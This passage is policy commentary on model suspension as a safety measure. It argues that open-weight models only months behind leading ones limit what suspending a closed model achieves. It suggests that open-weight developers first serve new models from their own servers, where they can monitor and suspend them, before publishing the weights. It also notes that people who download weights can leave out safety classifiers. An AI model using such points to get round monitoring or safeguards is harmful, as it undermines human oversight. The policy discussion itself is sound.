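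Open-weight models limit what a suspension can achieve, even when the suspended model is closed. The signatories of the open letter argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If they are right, suspending a leading model keeps its abilities from attackers for months at most. That may still be enough time for defenders to repair the most exposed systems.

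Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do most of this work before publication. They can first offer a new model through their own servers, where they can still monitor and suspend it, and publish the weights some months later. But this trial tests the model together with its classifiers, which people who download the weights can leave out, so the decision to publish should depend on how much uplift the model gives without any safeguards.
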